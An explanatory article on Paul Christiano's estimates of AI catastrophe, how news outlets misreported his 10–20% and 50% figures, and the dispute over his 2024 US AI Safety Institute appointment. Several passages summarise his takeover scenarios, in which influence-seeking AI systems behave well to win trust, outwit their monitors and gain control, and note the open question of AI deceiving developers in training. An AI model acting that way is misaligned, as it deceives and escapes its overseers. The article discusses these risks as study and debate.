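# Paul Christiano's probability estimates of AI catastrophe and the dispute over his US AI Safety Institute appointment

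## Who Paul Christiano is and what a probability of AI catastrophe measures

Paul Christiano is an American researcher in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems do what their developers intend. In April 2023 he gave several estimates of the chance that advanced AI would end badly. Over the next year, news reports put his figure at 10%, 20% or 50%, all of which were numbers he had given himself.

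The difference began to matter on April 16, 2024, when US Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo named him head of AI safety at the US AI Safety Institute (AISI). SiliconANGLE's *Five new members added to the US AI Safety Institute* (2024) introduced him in its first sentence as someone who had once predicted a 50% chance of doom for humanity.

### His career up to the appointment

Christiano studied mathematics at MIT and received a PhD in computer science from Berkeley in 2017. He then joined OpenAI, where he became one of the main developers of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people pick the better of two outputs from a model, and a second model learns to predict their choices. Training then adjusts the first model to produce outputs that the second model scores highly. According to METR's profile of him, Christiano led the research for the 2017 paper *Deep reinforcement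 learning from human preferences*, which set out the method.

He went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team and left in January 2021. In *AMA* (2021), a public question-and-answer session, Christiano said he left mainly because he wanted to do more theoretical work. He added that he probably would have left sooner if a colleague's departure had not put him in charge of the team. That spring he founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit where he was at first the only staff member. ARC later built up a group that tested whether new models had dangerous abilities, and in December 2023 that group became a separate organization, METR.

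He also had ties to effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence to decide how to do the most good. By 2021 he was a technical advisor to Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), an interview with the research group AI Impacts, he said he reasoned from a longtermist perspective, which gives priority to humanity's long-term future. People objected to these ties when he was considered for the government post.

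AISI was part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency, which does not regulate companies. The department set up the institute in November 2023, at President Biden's direction, to test advanced AI. In NIST's *U.S. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo Announces Expansion of U.S. AI Safety Institute* (2024), the agency's director, Laurie Locascio, described the new team's task as establishing the "measurement science" behind safe AI. NIST's *Paul Christiano (Fed)* (2024) lists Christiano's duties as designing and running tests of the most capable models, especially for abilities that bear on national security, and giving guidance on such tests and on reducing the risks. It does not list estimating the odds of catastrophe. According to NIST, the institute took its present name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation,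 in June 2025.

### What the numbers measure

A figure like 20% in this debate is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something will happen, because nobody can calculate a rate from past AI catastrophes. Someone who sincerely holds a 20% probability should think odds of four to one against the event are fair.

Such figures are hard to check. If a weather forecaster gives a 20% chance of rain on a thousand different days, we can count whether it rained on about two hundred of them, but powerful AI arrives only once. Suppose Ann gives catastrophe a 10% chance, Ben gives it 50%, and no catastrophe happens. Ann gave that outcome a 90% chance and Ben gave it 50%, so it favors Ann by 1.8 to 1, which is weak evidence that she judged better.

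Christiano acknowledged that his estimates were unstable, telling AI Impacts, "If you asked me a second time you'll get all different numbers." In the 2021 question session, he gave 2065 as his median date for AI that would double the world economy every four years. He noted that this did not match an answer he had given earlier in the session, and said he was leaving the mismatch in so readers could see how stable the figures were.

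A probability also depends on what its owner takes for granted. An all-things-considered estimate already allows for whatever people will do to prevent the outcome. A conditional estimate holds only if something else is true, for instance that nobody tries. The two fit together by simple arithmetic:

P(catastrophe) = P(catastrophe if people try) × P(people try) + P(catastrophe if they don't) × P(they don't)

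If the risk is 10% with a serious effort and 50% without one, and a serious effort is 90% likely, the overall risk is 0.09 + 0.05, or 14%. These numbers are all consistent with each other, but a reporter who prints the 50% without mentioning that it assumes no serious effort has more than tripled the overall estimate.

One person's published figures can vary widely depending on the conditions attached to them. AI Impacts' *Quantitative Estimates of AI Risk* (2023), a draft table of published figures, lists three from a single 2019 interview with the AI safety researcher Adam Gleave. He put the chance that AI causes a significant risk of harm at 60–70% with no safety work, 30–40% with a middling amount and 10–20% in the best case. The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith based his 2021 estimate on six steps, each conditional on the ones before: 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplied together,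 these give about 5%, so quoting any one of them alone would make him sound far more alarmed than he was.

People usually call the probability of a catastrophic outcome from AI "p(doom)". The term has no agreed outcome, period or conditions. PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a halt to frontier AI development, publishes a list of these estimates by person and concedes that the time horizon is often missing, which makes them hard to compare. The outcomes also vary. In the AI Impacts table, Eliezer Yudkowsky's figure of nearly 100% is for AI killing everyone, while James Fodor's 0.05% is for unaligned AI usurping humanity and establishing permanent dominance over it. Those two would disagree under any definition, but different definitions could account for the whole gap between people whose numbers are closer together.

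Three outcomes matter for Christiano's figures. An *AI takeover* means that AI systems gain lasting control over humanity's future against human wishes, whether or not anyone dies. *Extinction* means that humanity dies out, though Christiano's 2023 figure was for the death of more than half of all people. An *irreversibly bad future*, the broadest category, means that humanity has permanently damaged its prospects, by takeover, mass death or some other route.

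These outcomes overlap but are not the same. AI systems could take control and leave people alive. A war fought with new weapons could kill most people without leaving AI in control. A society can also go permanently wrong while everyone is alive and humans are nominally in charge. An invented set of 100 equally likely futures shows how these differences affect the probabilities.

| Futures, out of 100 | AI takeover | Most people die | Irreversibly bad |
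|---|---|---|---|
| 10: AI systems take control and most people die | yes | yes | yes |
| 10: AI systems take control and people live on | yes | no | yes |
| 5: a war with AI-designed weapons ruins civilization for good | no | yes | yes |
| 15: people survive under a permanent human tyranny | no | no | yes |
| 60: none of these happens | no | no | no |
| **Total "yes"** | **20** | **15** | **40** |

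Someone who holds exactly these beliefs can answer 15%, 20% or 40%, depending on which outcome they are asked about, without changing their mind. Adding the three to get 75% would be a mistake, because it would count some futures two or three times. The table also implies a 50% chance (10 in 20) that most people die if AI takes over.

The broadest category has no clear boundary. A commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model*, a forum post that charts his 2023 figures, objected that "good" and "irreversibly messed up" do not cover every case. The commenter's example was a dictatorship that AI keeps stable under one immortal human. That is plainly bad, but whether it is irreversibly bad depends on many further questions. Two people could picture the same future and classify it differently, so an estimate for this category involves more guesswork than one for mass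 death.

### The catastrophe he had described

Christiano had been writing about how AI might go wrong for years before newspapers quoted his probability estimates. He began his best-known account, *What failure looks like* (2019), by saying that failure would probably not look like the stereotype of a malicious system that surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone else.

Christiano argues that part of the problem is measurement. Trial and error works well for goals whose results show up quickly, such as persuading Bob to vote for Alice, but is little use for helping Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice. Machine learning widens this gap because it can search an enormous number of strategies for whatever raises the score. In the scenario he called "going out with a whimper," companies pursuing measured profit eventually manipulate customers and capture regulators, and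 police forces pursuing fewer complaints eventually suppress them. People fix the measures for a while, until the fixes become too complex for human reasoning and they hand that work over to automated trial and error too. Many people keep getting richer as this happens, and there may be no moment when everyone agrees that humans have lost control.

The other part concerns systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that seeks influence has good reason to perform well because people will then rely on it more. A high score cannot distinguish it from a system that is simply doing its job, and watchdogs help only as long as they can outthink the systems they watch. Eventually society depends so heavily on automation that it could not recover if many systems failed together, and from then on influence-seeking systems have little reason to keep behaving well.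 Christiano expected the break to come during a period of strain, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, with one failure setting off the next. He called this "going out with a bang." He also allowed for a bloodless version, in which military leaders issue an order that is ignored.

So the post does describe a sudden collapse, but only after AI has spread through the economy and the state. A commenter in the forum discussion of *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* complained that the post's original wording had led journalists to think the risk of sudden or violent takeover was fairly low. The current text gives little support for that reading. Christiano assigns no probability to either ending, and he warns that with fast enough progress his expectations would start to resemble the stock picture.

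In December 2021, Christiano described what an AI catastrophe might look like for people in an interview with Daniel Filan on AXRP, a podcast on AI risk. He asked listeners to imagine a world of 10 billion people and perhaps 100 billion AI systems of human ability, which did nearly all the work and wanted something other than what people want. By default, the AI systems would run most of the important militaries. Even so, his best guess was that the world would "gradually drift off the rails", with people understanding less and less of what was happening. He compared them to a very rich man who gives instructions to subordinates, sees no results, and can never find out whom to hold responsible. He expected violence mainly if people pushed back hard, for instance by trying to switch the AI systems off, and he doubted they would.

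Filan asked why anyone would walk into this when smaller failures would give warning. Christiano answered that the obvious fix handles every problem anyone has seen so far. If a system cheats to look good this week, its developers can train it on how the week looks a month later. The failures that remain play out over a longer period than anyone has yet observed, so nobody can point to a track record when arguing that they are coming. He had also already lost some faith in warnings that people do notice. In the 2021 question session, he said the response to COVID had made him think slow disasters were more likely, with everyone watching and yelling but still unable to do much. He said his "total probability on doom" had gone up as a result, but didn't give the new figure.

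In this picture, AI could take over through slow drift without killing anyone, so Christiano's view required separate probabilities for takeover and mass death.

### The figures he gave before 2023

In August 2019, Christiano told AI Impacts that alignment alone came to about "10% doominess". He meant that "the future is 10% worse than it would otherwise be in expectation" because of a failure to align AI, which is a measure of expected loss rather than the probability of a catastrophe. He added, "I made up 10%, it's kind of a random number." He said the figure was under 50%, and above 10% if AI came soon. It covered only the danger from AI systems that are not even trying to do what their makers want.

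A loss "in expectation" is the chance of each outcome multiplied by the share of the future's value lost in that outcome, summed over all outcomes. A 10% expected loss could mean a 10% chance of losing everything or a 20% chance of losing half. Unless some outcomes are worse than an empty universe, the chance that something goes wrong must be at least as large as the expected loss, and may be much larger. Christiano told the same interviewers that even unaligned AI was "probably not that bad", which suggests that he put the chance of ending up with it above 10%.

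Christiano did not give a higher estimate because he saw several ways to avoid catastrophe, which he called saving throws. There might be no real problem, though he put the odds that there was one at about two to one. People might cope with the problem just by trying, solve it on paper beforehand, or choose not to build systems that would destroy what they value. He acknowledged that these possibilities are not independent, since a civilization too incompetent to solve the problem is also more likely to build such systems anyway. He thought really understanding the problem in advance might cut the loss from 10% to 5%.

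By the time of the AXRP interview, the figure had risen slightly. Christiano told Filan that a failure to align AI makes the future "10% or 20% worse, or something like that, in expectation". When Filan asked whether this assumed that alignment had failed, Christiano said the figure was unconditional. He would put the loss close to 100% if he knew that people had failed at alignment as badly as possible.

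Figures like these are easy to misclassify. The AI Impacts table correctly describes the 2019 number as how much worse the future is in expectation, but lists it as 0.1 in a column headed "Probability", among other people's estimates of the chances of extinction and takeover. In December 2023 the table still listed it as Christiano's most recent public estimate, although he had given several new ones eight months earlier.

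## April 2023: the podcast figures and the post that explained them

The first of the new estimates came on Bankless, a podcast mainly about cryptocurrency whose hosts, David Hoffman and Ryan Sean Adams, had recently turned to AI. Yudkowsky had told them it was almost certainly too late to solve alignment, and then the economist Robin Hanson had told them an AI catastrophe was possible but not probable. Christiano was their third guest on the subject. Bankless released the episode, *How to Solve AI Alignment with Paul Christiano* (2023), to subscribers on April 22 and to everyone else two days later.

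### The answer on the podcast

The hosts asked about the odds early on. The episode's list of topics puts "Percentage Likelihood of Death by AI" at 9:20 and the discussion of timing about two minutes later. Hoffman, in *Why you need to listen to our conversation with Paul Christiano*, reported the question as "What are our chances of the AI alignment doom scenario playing out?" According to Business Insider's *Ex-OpenAI researcher says there's a 50% chance AI development could end in* (2023), the hosts asked for the likelihood of a "full-out Eliezer Yudkowsky doom scenario", which would mean AI killing everyone.

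Christiano answered that there was maybe a "10-20% chance of AI takeover, [with] many [or] most humans dead", and that he took it quite seriously. He said Yudkowsky expects an extremely fast transformation once AI arrives, while he himself imagined about a year between AI systems that are "a pretty big deal" and much faster change. On that view, he said, many troubles would seem to be caused by AI "because they happen very shortly after you build AI". Overall, he said, there was maybe "more up to a 50/50 chance of doom" soon after AI reaches human level.

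The remark about timing explains why the second figure is much higher. Suppose new technology will eventually let people fight a war that kills billions. If AI speeds up research only slightly, that war might come forty years after the first human-level AI, and few people would call it an AI disaster. If AI packs decades of change into a few years, the same war comes right after human-level AI and looks like an AI problem, even though people started it and no AI system took control. That war counts toward the 50% but not the 10–20%.

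The order of the two figures therefore matters, as does the sentence between them. The Independent's *ChatGPT creator says there's 50% chance AI ends in 'doom'* also quotes that sentence. Bove (2023), in *OpenAI's former top safety researcher says there's a '10 to 20% chance'*, omitted it and printed the 50-50 figure first, immediately followed by the takeover figure. In that version, "overall" has nothing to refer back to, and Christiano seems to give two unrelated odds for the same event.

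Hoffman's announcement of the episode gives only the 10–20% figure, which he described as the chance of AI misalignment leading to a catastrophic outcome for the human race. He evidently took that as the answer to his question. People also already associated that figure with Christiano. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *Why I Am Not (As Much Of) A Doomer (As Some People)* (March 13, 2023) listed his estimate as 10–20%, below the roughly 30% it gave for the average person working in alignment. The list follows a sentence about the risk of human extinction, so a reader would naturally take the number as Christiano's odds of extinction. On the podcast, Christiano gave the same range for a takeover in which many or most people die.

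He also told the hosts how he thought people would most likely die, a scenario close to the one in *What failure looks like*. As Bove quotes him, people would first deploy a lot of AI everywhere, rather than have it come "out of the blue", and by then they could not survive if all those systems turned on them.

### The figures in the post

On April 27, three days after the general release, Christiano published a short post, *My views on "doom"*. He explained in the comments that he wrote it largely because he had quoted a few numbers on a podcast and had seen some people misinterpret them. He begins the post by saying that people often ask him how likely "a really bad outcome from AI" is, and that this question has many versions with different answers. He then answers three of them and splits each answer into parts.

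| Outcome | Probability |
|---|---|
| **AI takeover** | **22%** |
| Humans build AI systems that take over (counting anything before human cognitive labor is basically obsolete) | 15% |
| The AI that humans build doesn't take over, but it builds smarter AI and a takeover comes later | 7% |
| **Most humans die within 10 years of powerful AI** | **20%** |
| They die because of an AI takeover | 11% |
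| They die for other reasons, such as more destructive war or terrorism, as a direct result of building AI or in the rapid change soon after | 9% |
| **Irreversibly bad future within 10 years of powerful AI** | **46%** |
| AI takeover (the 22% above) | 22% |
| Additional extinction (the 9% above) | 9% |
| Humanity goes permanently wrong in some other way during a period of accelerated change | 15% |

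"Powerful AI" here means AI that can make human labor obsolete. Each total is the sum of its parts: 15 + 7 = 22, 11 + 9 = 20, and 22 + 9 + 15 = 46.

The 7% covers a problem people tend to forget. Even if humans build AI systems that do what they want, those systems may build even smarter ones and face an alignment problem of their own. The last 15% is for failures such as "driving ourselves crazy, creating a permanent dystopia, making unwise commitments". One commenter was surprised that this figure was as large as the one for takeover by AI that humans build, and suggested that such a neglected danger might be a great opportunity to reduce risk. Someone who replied was more doubtful, because these failures would come later, when people already had a huge amount of superhuman AI labor to draw on, so anything done in advance would probably have less influence on them.

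Like the totals in the invented example of 100 futures, these three overlap and can't be added up to 88%. Splitting the 46% into parts that don't overlap shows where the double counting comes in:

- 11%: AI takes over and most people die within ten years. This part is in all three totals.
- 11%: AI takes over and most people are still alive after ten years. It is in the takeover total and the 46%.
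- 9%: most people die without a takeover. It is in the deaths total and the 46%.
- 15%: neither happens, but the future is irreversibly bad anyway. It is only in the 46%.

Counting the first part three times, the next two twice and the last once gives 33 + 22 + 18 + 15 = 88, whereas counting each once gives 46.

Of the 46 percentage points Christiano assigned to "doom", 26 cover outcomes in which most people are still alive ten years after powerful AI arrives, and 24 cover outcomes in which AI never takes over. One commenter asked for a short phrase to describe the 46%, because "AI risk" seemed wrong for an outcome that, in Christiano's view, mostly didn't come from AI.

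The other 54% includes every future that is terrible but recoverable, as well as any damage that people do after the ten years are up. The recoverable futures could include the AI-backed dictatorship that a commenter on *Graphical representations of Paul Christiano's doom model* described.

In reply to commenters, Christiano said that the 20% was fairly close to his estimate of the average share of humanity that would be killed. He also admitted that he had used the 9% somewhat imprecisely. The post first gives it as the chance that most humans die without a takeover, then as "additional extinction probability" in the breakdown of the 46%. He had assumed that the two were very similar, which he thought was "kind of close to true", though he wasn't sure.

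Another reader noticed that the figures imply a good chance of surviving a takeover. Christiano replied that this was mainly because AI systems might care about humans a small amount, whether through ordinary morality or because their values turn out complicated and messy. That could be enough, because a system that controlled the world's resources would need only a tiny part of them to keep people alive. He had not thought deeply about it because a world run by AI that doesn't care very much about humans seemed pretty bad for humans anyway. He agreed that it matters whether the chance of everyone dying is 10%, 50% or 90%, but said it made little difference to what he worked on.

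### The ten-year limit on the 11%

As the post is worded, Christiano's figures imply that at least half of all takeovers would kill most people. The commenter who had charted the figures in a spreadsheet pointed out that dividing 11 by 22 doesn't quite give the share. The 11% is part of the 20%, so it only counts deaths within ten years of powerful AI, while the 22% for takeover has no time limit. Some takeovers might kill most people later than that. If there were a 3% chance of this, the share would be 14 out of 22, or 64%.

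When someone asked about the same ambiguity in the 7%, Christiano said that almost all of his takeover probability fell within the ten years, and that his views weren't precise enough to separate the two readings. His answer mostly settles when the takeover would happen, and it explains why he could include the whole 22% in the 46%, which does have a ten-year limit. But it leaves open when people would die, since an AI system could take control in year three and leave most people alive until year thirty. That possibility matters because Christiano had earlier described a world that drifts slowly out of human control, but he gave no figure for such a delay.

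### How the podcast figures fit the post

The podcast's 50% is close to the post's 46%. Both figures cover every route to a very bad future in the period soon after AI catches up with people. Christiano said his estimates were rough, so the small gap between them isn't meaningful.

The 10–20% is harder to match to a figure in the post. Business Insider added the "with" that joins the takeover to the deaths, so Christiano connected the two more loosely in speech than in the printed quotation. If he meant a takeover that also kills most people, the matching figure is 11%, near the bottom of his range. But he said "many" as well as "most", and a takeover that killed a third of humanity would count as "many". If he mainly meant takeover, the 15% for AI that humans build is in the middle of the range and the full 22% is just above it. I think we can say only that the post doesn't contradict the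 podcast on any of these readings.

On the narrowest reading, the first podcast figure corresponds to 11% and the second to 46%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Of these, 11 are for AI takeovers that most people survive, 9 are for mass death from causes such as war, and 15 are for other ways things could go permanently wrong. None of the 35 points is for AI taking over and killing most people, which is probably what most readers pictured when headlines the following week announced a 50% chance of "doom".

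### How much weight he put on them

Christiano called all of these numbers "best guesses" and said they did not come from a calibrated model. He asked readers to treat them as having "0.5 significant figures", which is coarser than the one significant figure that distinguishes 20% from 30%. Figures like 22% and 46% look more exact than they are because they are sums of smaller guesses.

He also warned that he gave different numbers on different days, sometimes because of new evidence but normally because his belief was so imprecise. He might say 50% one day, 66% the next and 33% the day after. Moving from 50% to 66% or 33% roughly doubles or halves the odds. If his other estimates were equally unsteady, the 46% could be anything from about 30% to 63% on another day, and the 22% could be from about 12% to 36%. A commenter suggested that he report his average and his usual range instead of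 his belief on the day of writing, which would have been more informative and harder to shorten to a single number.

His last caveat was that only the 15% for takeover by AI that humans build was "even really related" to his day job. He had thought about the other questions only a bit in passing. He wouldn't recommend deferring to the 15%, and he "definitely wouldn't recommend deferring to anything else". So 31 of the 46 points in his 46% estimate, the figure closest to the famous 50%, come from guesses that he had no professional basis for and told people not to rely on. That is about two-thirds of the total.

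### What happens if nobody tries

A commenter asked whether the figures assumed that people would try to prevent disaster. Christiano answered that they did, calling them "all-things-considered estimates".

Another commenter thought this mixed two questions, and wanted separate estimates of the risk if governance turned out to be mostly ineffective and of the chance that society would react well enough. The commenter put the first at 95% or more, on the intuition that building transformative AI is somewhat easier than aligning it. The commenter found the second harder to estimate, seeing the world's response to COVID and the race between AI companies as discouraging, and some of the reactions to an open letter calling for a pause as mildly encouraging.

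Christiano's answer was much lower. He was somewhat optimistic that takeover might not happen even with no policy effort, because companies might fix the problem to make a good product, or because their staff and leaders were modestly concerned. He first suggested a 50% chance of takeover in that case, compared with his 22% with realistic efforts. He then corrected himself, saying the 50% was for takeover by AI systems that humans build, for which his estimate with realistic efforts was 15%. If the lack of effort continued indefinitely, he expected the figure to rise to perhaps 80–90%, provided nothing else went wrong first.

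By the end of April 2023 Christiano had given 50% as the answer to two different questions. The podcast figure was the chance of any kind of doom if people tried to prevent it, while the figure in the comments was the chance of one kind of takeover if nobody tried. Going from 50% to 15% means he expected ordinary efforts to remove about 70% of the risk from AI that humans build, which makes this one of his more hopeful estimates. A warning he gave in September 2026 was also conditional. He said people would permanently lose control of superintelligence (AI much better than humans at almost everything) if they built it "without more robust alignment", as quoted in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026).

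He didn't fully trust the conditional number. He said it is hard to separate voluntary measures by companies from government regulation, and that "no effort" may not describe a coherent world. In his version of that world, there are no new laws against AI, but developers still sell it to police forces and armies, which use it to enforce the law and to win wars against rivals who also have AI.

The commenter then explained that the 95% had always meant the risk if whatever people tried turned out to be insufficient, not the risk if they tried nothing. This makes the 95% less impressive, because insufficient measures lead to disaster almost by definition, unless luck prevents it. It also means that the 95% and the 50% measure different things.

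There was still a real disagreement underneath. The commenter was confident that a small team would eventually, and maybe within a few years, be able to build superintelligence in secret without massive resources, and that aligning such a system would be dramatically harder than building it. If so, only very drastic government action would be enough, and the world was not on course for it. Christiano thought nobody was in a position to be that confident. He listed some things that were still unknown:

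- whether AI systems would behave well in training only to deceive their developers
- whether a model trained to answer easy questions honestly would also be honest about hard ones
- how much intellectual work AI would do for people before it was able to take over

Christiano had little sympathy for people who were confident either way about whether the problem was real and hard to fix. But he accepted that someone who was sure of the danger could reasonably double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 22% to 44%. The main disagreement was therefore about how hard alignment would turn out to be, and with his 50%, Christiano came close to admitting that he didn't know.

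### Whether the numbers add anything

One commenter responded with a rival set of estimates and then questioned the point of making them. This commenter started with a 33% chance that the future wouldn't fit any of the categories people were using. Within the other 67%, there was a 10% chance of a catastrophe from misuse, such as AI-designed weapons. If that didn't happen, it came down to whether people solved alignment before AI became able to take over the world, which the commenter thought 60% likely. This works out as follows:

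- takeover: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 24%
- misuse catastrophe: 0.67 × 0.1 = 7%
- things turn out fine: 0.67 × 0.9 × 0.6 = 36%
- something else: 33%

The 24% is almost the same as Christiano's 22%. The commenter guessed that this mostly showed how uninformative explicit probabilities are in this area, and didn't take it as confirmation. That seems right to me, because two people who are very unsure about a danger they both take seriously will often give estimates of around a quarter, so their agreement is not much evidence about the danger.

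Christiano largely agreed. He said his numbers added little beyond quantifying a basic stance, which he then described. He said that AI takeover could really happen and is not an exotic scenario, and that by the time powerful AI exists, the world will probably be changing so fast that a lot will happen in the next ten years. He also considered the world reasonably robust against extinction, but not against takeover or other failures, because there is "no outer feedback loop keeping things on the rails". The commenter agreed with all of this, despite having said earlier that the world was very robust and that derailing it would take active effort.

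Still, at least one reader learned something from the numbers that the words alone might not have conveyed. This commenter, who put the chance of an irreversibly bad future at 80–90%, had assumed that Christiano's figure was closer to 20% than to 50%, and wrote that the two of them were not as far apart as expected.

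## May 2023 to April 2024: how the 50% figure reached the appointment dispute

Business Insider, Fortune and The Independent reported on the podcast on May 3, 2023. None mentioned Christiano's clarifying post, which had been public for six days. Bove, who wrote Fortune's article, did quote from Christiano's 2021 question session on LessWrong, the discussion site where the new post had also appeared.

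### One interview, several headlines

Christiano had given two figures on the podcast, and Futurism and TechRadar reported different ones. Al-Sibai's Futurism article, *Ex-OpenAI Safety Researcher Says There’s a 20% Chance of AI Apocalypse*, used the top of the lower range. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* used the higher figure and credited Business Insider for the story.

| Outlet | Chance in the headline | Outcome in the headline |
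|---|---|---|
| Fortune (Bove) | 10 to 20% | AI takes over and many or most humans die |
| Futurism (Al-Sibai) | 20% | "AI apocalypse" |
| Business Insider | 50% | AI development could end in "doom" |
| The Independent | 50% | AI ends in "doom" |
| TechRadar | 50% | AI spells doom for humanity |

Decrypt, a site that mostly covers cryptocurrency, also led with 50%.

Fortune's headline is the most accurate of these because it applies the number to the same outcome Christiano did. Business Insider's is defensible because "doom" was his own word, the headline kept it in quotation marks, and the article gave both figures in the order he said them. But people who saw only that headline couldn't tell that his "doom" included wars between humans.

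The Independent left out the 10–20% estimate. It wrote that Christiano saw a significant chance of "the destruction of humanity", then gave the 50/50 figure, then quoted him on the most likely way "we die". Each quotation is genuine, but a reader would conclude that he thought AI had a 50% chance of killing everyone. The article also called him one of the creators of ChatGPT, which came out nearly two years after he left OpenAI. He had helped develop RLHF, a method used to train it.

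Business Insider asked Christiano for comment outside normal working hours and had no immediate reply.

### The reported revolt at NIST

The 50% figure next became important in March 2024, because VentureBeat reported that NIST staff and scientists had threatened to resign over Christiano's expected appointment to AISI. The article didn't include the figure. Its headline called the threats a revolt, and it relied on at least two anonymous sources who, it said, had direct knowledge of the situation.

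These sources said staff feared that Christiano's association with effective altruism and longtermism could compromise the institute's objectivity and integrity. One source also alleged that NIST had rushed him through the hiring process without anyone knowing until that day. The choice had supposedly come straight from Raimondo, although the post was not political. VentureBeat did not quote a probability of catastrophe or report any complaint about one.

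The first complaint stemmed partly from effective altruism's poor reputation at the time. Sam Bankman-Fried, the movement's most famous donor, was in jail after the collapse of his cryptocurrency exchange FTX. VentureBeat also reported the criticism that the movement's focus on a future AI catastrophe drew attention away from harms people could already measure, such as bias, misinformation and ordinary cybersecurity failures. That criticism is similar to an objection to Christiano's estimates but distinct from it, since people outside the movement can also think catastrophe is likely, and a member can be biased without ever estimating its probability.

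The complaint about rushed hiring followed an earlier one about how NIST was running the institute. In December 2023, House Science Committee members from both parties wrote to NIST to criticize its lack of transparency, objecting that it had not announced a competitive process for AISI-related research grants. They were mainly concerned about a possible grant to RAND, a think tank with ties to effective altruism. According to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND’s influence on AI safety body* (2023), RAND had also played an important advisory role in shaping President Biden's executive order on AI, which gave NIST much of its AI work.

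It is unclear how many people threatened to resign. On a discussion forum for effective altruists, who had a stake in the story, one reader argued that the sources probably didn't work at NIST, since VentureBeat would have mentioned it if they did. Another replied that a source inside the agency might fear that managers would trace the leak. A third pointed out that the two sources could be two unhappy people who might themselves resign. One reader thought the story was more likely than not to be broadly correct, but conceded that "revolt" would be misleading if only one or two people were involved.

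Two sources seem enough to make it likely that some people at NIST were angry, but they can't show how widespread the anger was. VentureBeat asked Raimondo, AISI director Elizabeth Kelly and Christiano for comment and promised to add any reply, but the article contains none.

### From "doom" to "wiping out humanity"

A week later, The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* added the 50% figure to coverage of the dispute. It said the reported mutiny began after staff discovered that NIST was fast-tracking a leading doomer "who predicts a '50/50' chance of AI wiping out humanity". Further down, it described Christiano's odds of AI eradicating humanity as "a coin flip" and said these views had contributed to the controversy.

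Christiano never gave that estimate. His post put the chance that most people die within ten years of powerful AI at 20% from all causes, and at 11% from an AI takeover. The 50% figure was about 2.5 to 4.5 times as high as these estimates, even before accounting for the difference between most people dying and everyone dying.

The Daily Beast's article suggests how the mistake happened. It reproduced a social media post from April 25, 2023, two days before Christiano's clarification, in which Liron Shapira, who later hosted a podcast called Doom Debates, accurately reported that Christiano saw a 50% chance of doom once AI reaches human level. But the article also defined p(doom) as a term for estimates of AI wiping out humanity, and anyone who accepts that definition will read a 50% chance of doom as a 50% chance of extinction.

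The claim about the staff's motives had even less support. The Daily Beast cited VentureBeat for the mutiny, but VentureBeat had reported fears about a movement and a hiring process. Some staff may well have heard the 50% figure and disliked it, since it had been in headlines for ten months, but the Daily Beast gave no source for this.

It also introduced its subjects as people who believe AI "will become conscious and wipe out humanity". The scenarios in Christiano's *What failure looks like* don't depend on AI being conscious.

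### The appointment and how the press introduced him

Raimondo announced this appointment and four others on April 16, 2024. The announcement from NIST's parent department quoted her calling the new leaders "the best in their fields" and did not mention a staff dispute.

The first reports didn't mention a probability either. Axios' exclusive, *Biden administration taps top AI talent* (2024), described Christiano as a former OpenAI team leader who had pioneered safety techniques. Susan Rice, a former national security advisor, told Axios he was "precisely the caliber of expert we need now". Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said the hire showed that the Commerce Department was serious about handling AI risks in a "sensible, neutral, and balanced way". The anonymous staff had said they feared losing neutrality, though neither Rice nor Cuéllar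 was answering them directly. Government Executive's *NIST adds 5 new members to its AI Safety Institute* (2024), written for people who work in government, also left out both the probability and the word "doomer".

Ars Technica, SiliconANGLE and Benzinga, by contrast, cited the 50% figure when introducing him. Ars Technica also linked the reported revolt to his "doomer" views, as The Daily Beast had done a month earlier. Ars Technica's account therefore combined the staff dispute reported by VentureBeat with the figure reported by Business Insider, although neither outlet had connected the two.

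SiliconANGLE put "doomer" in its headline. Its phrase "doom for humanity" is milder than The Daily Beast's wording, since a permanent dystopia could count as doom. But SiliconANGLE reversed the order of the conversation, presenting the 50/50 figure as Christiano's reply when the podcast hosts asked about doom and the 10–20% figure as something he "added". He gave the 10–20% figure in answer to the hosts' question and the 50/50 figure afterwards.

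### Who objected, and to what

These reports name no NIST employee who objected and no member of Congress who cited the 50% or the 10–20% against Christiano. The closest example of such criticism is The Daily Beast article itself. The April coverage names nobody who had resigned, and neither NIST nor the Commerce Department appears to have publicly answered the claim of a revolt.

Some politicians did reject the idea behind such figures. In July 2024, Senator Ted Cruz, the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, called the existential dangers of AI "all theoretical". He also accused AI companies of placing former employees in government to write rules that would protect them from competition, according to the text of his speech in the committee's *Congress Should Not Allow a Big Govt-Big Tech Takeover of AI*. Christiano, a former OpenAI employee, may have seemed to fit that description,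 but Cruz did not name him, and Christiano had left OpenAI more than three years before NIST hired him.

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington and a prominent critic of talk about AI doom, objected instead to the "fantasy scenarios" in NIST's instructions. She meant the parts of Biden's executive order that told the agency to prepare for extreme dangers from AI. If she was right, replacing Christiano would have changed little, because the next head of AI safety would have had the same instructions.

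### Whether such estimates belong at a measurement agency

Ars Technica also reported a fear that appointing a "doomer" would encourage unscientific thinking at NIST that many critics regard as pure speculation. This objection deserves more attention than the 50% figure because it doesn't depend on whether reporters quoted Christiano accurately.

NIST lists "rigorous traceability" among its core competencies, which in measurement means that anyone can follow a result back through a documented series of comparisons to an agreed standard. Nobody can trace a 50% or 10% chance of doom the way a laboratory can trace the mass of a steel weight.

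The complaint is correct as a description of the numbers, and Christiano had already said much the same about his own. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, who puts the risk at 10–20%, has made a similar point, telling CNN that anyone who estimates such probabilities is "really just making a wild guess" (quoted in Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

This criticism is weaker as an objection to the appointment. NIST hired Christiano to test models, and two laboratories can independently check whether a model can help a novice make a dangerous pathogen. His estimates would have been a problem if the institute had published them as findings, but nobody reported any plan to do that.

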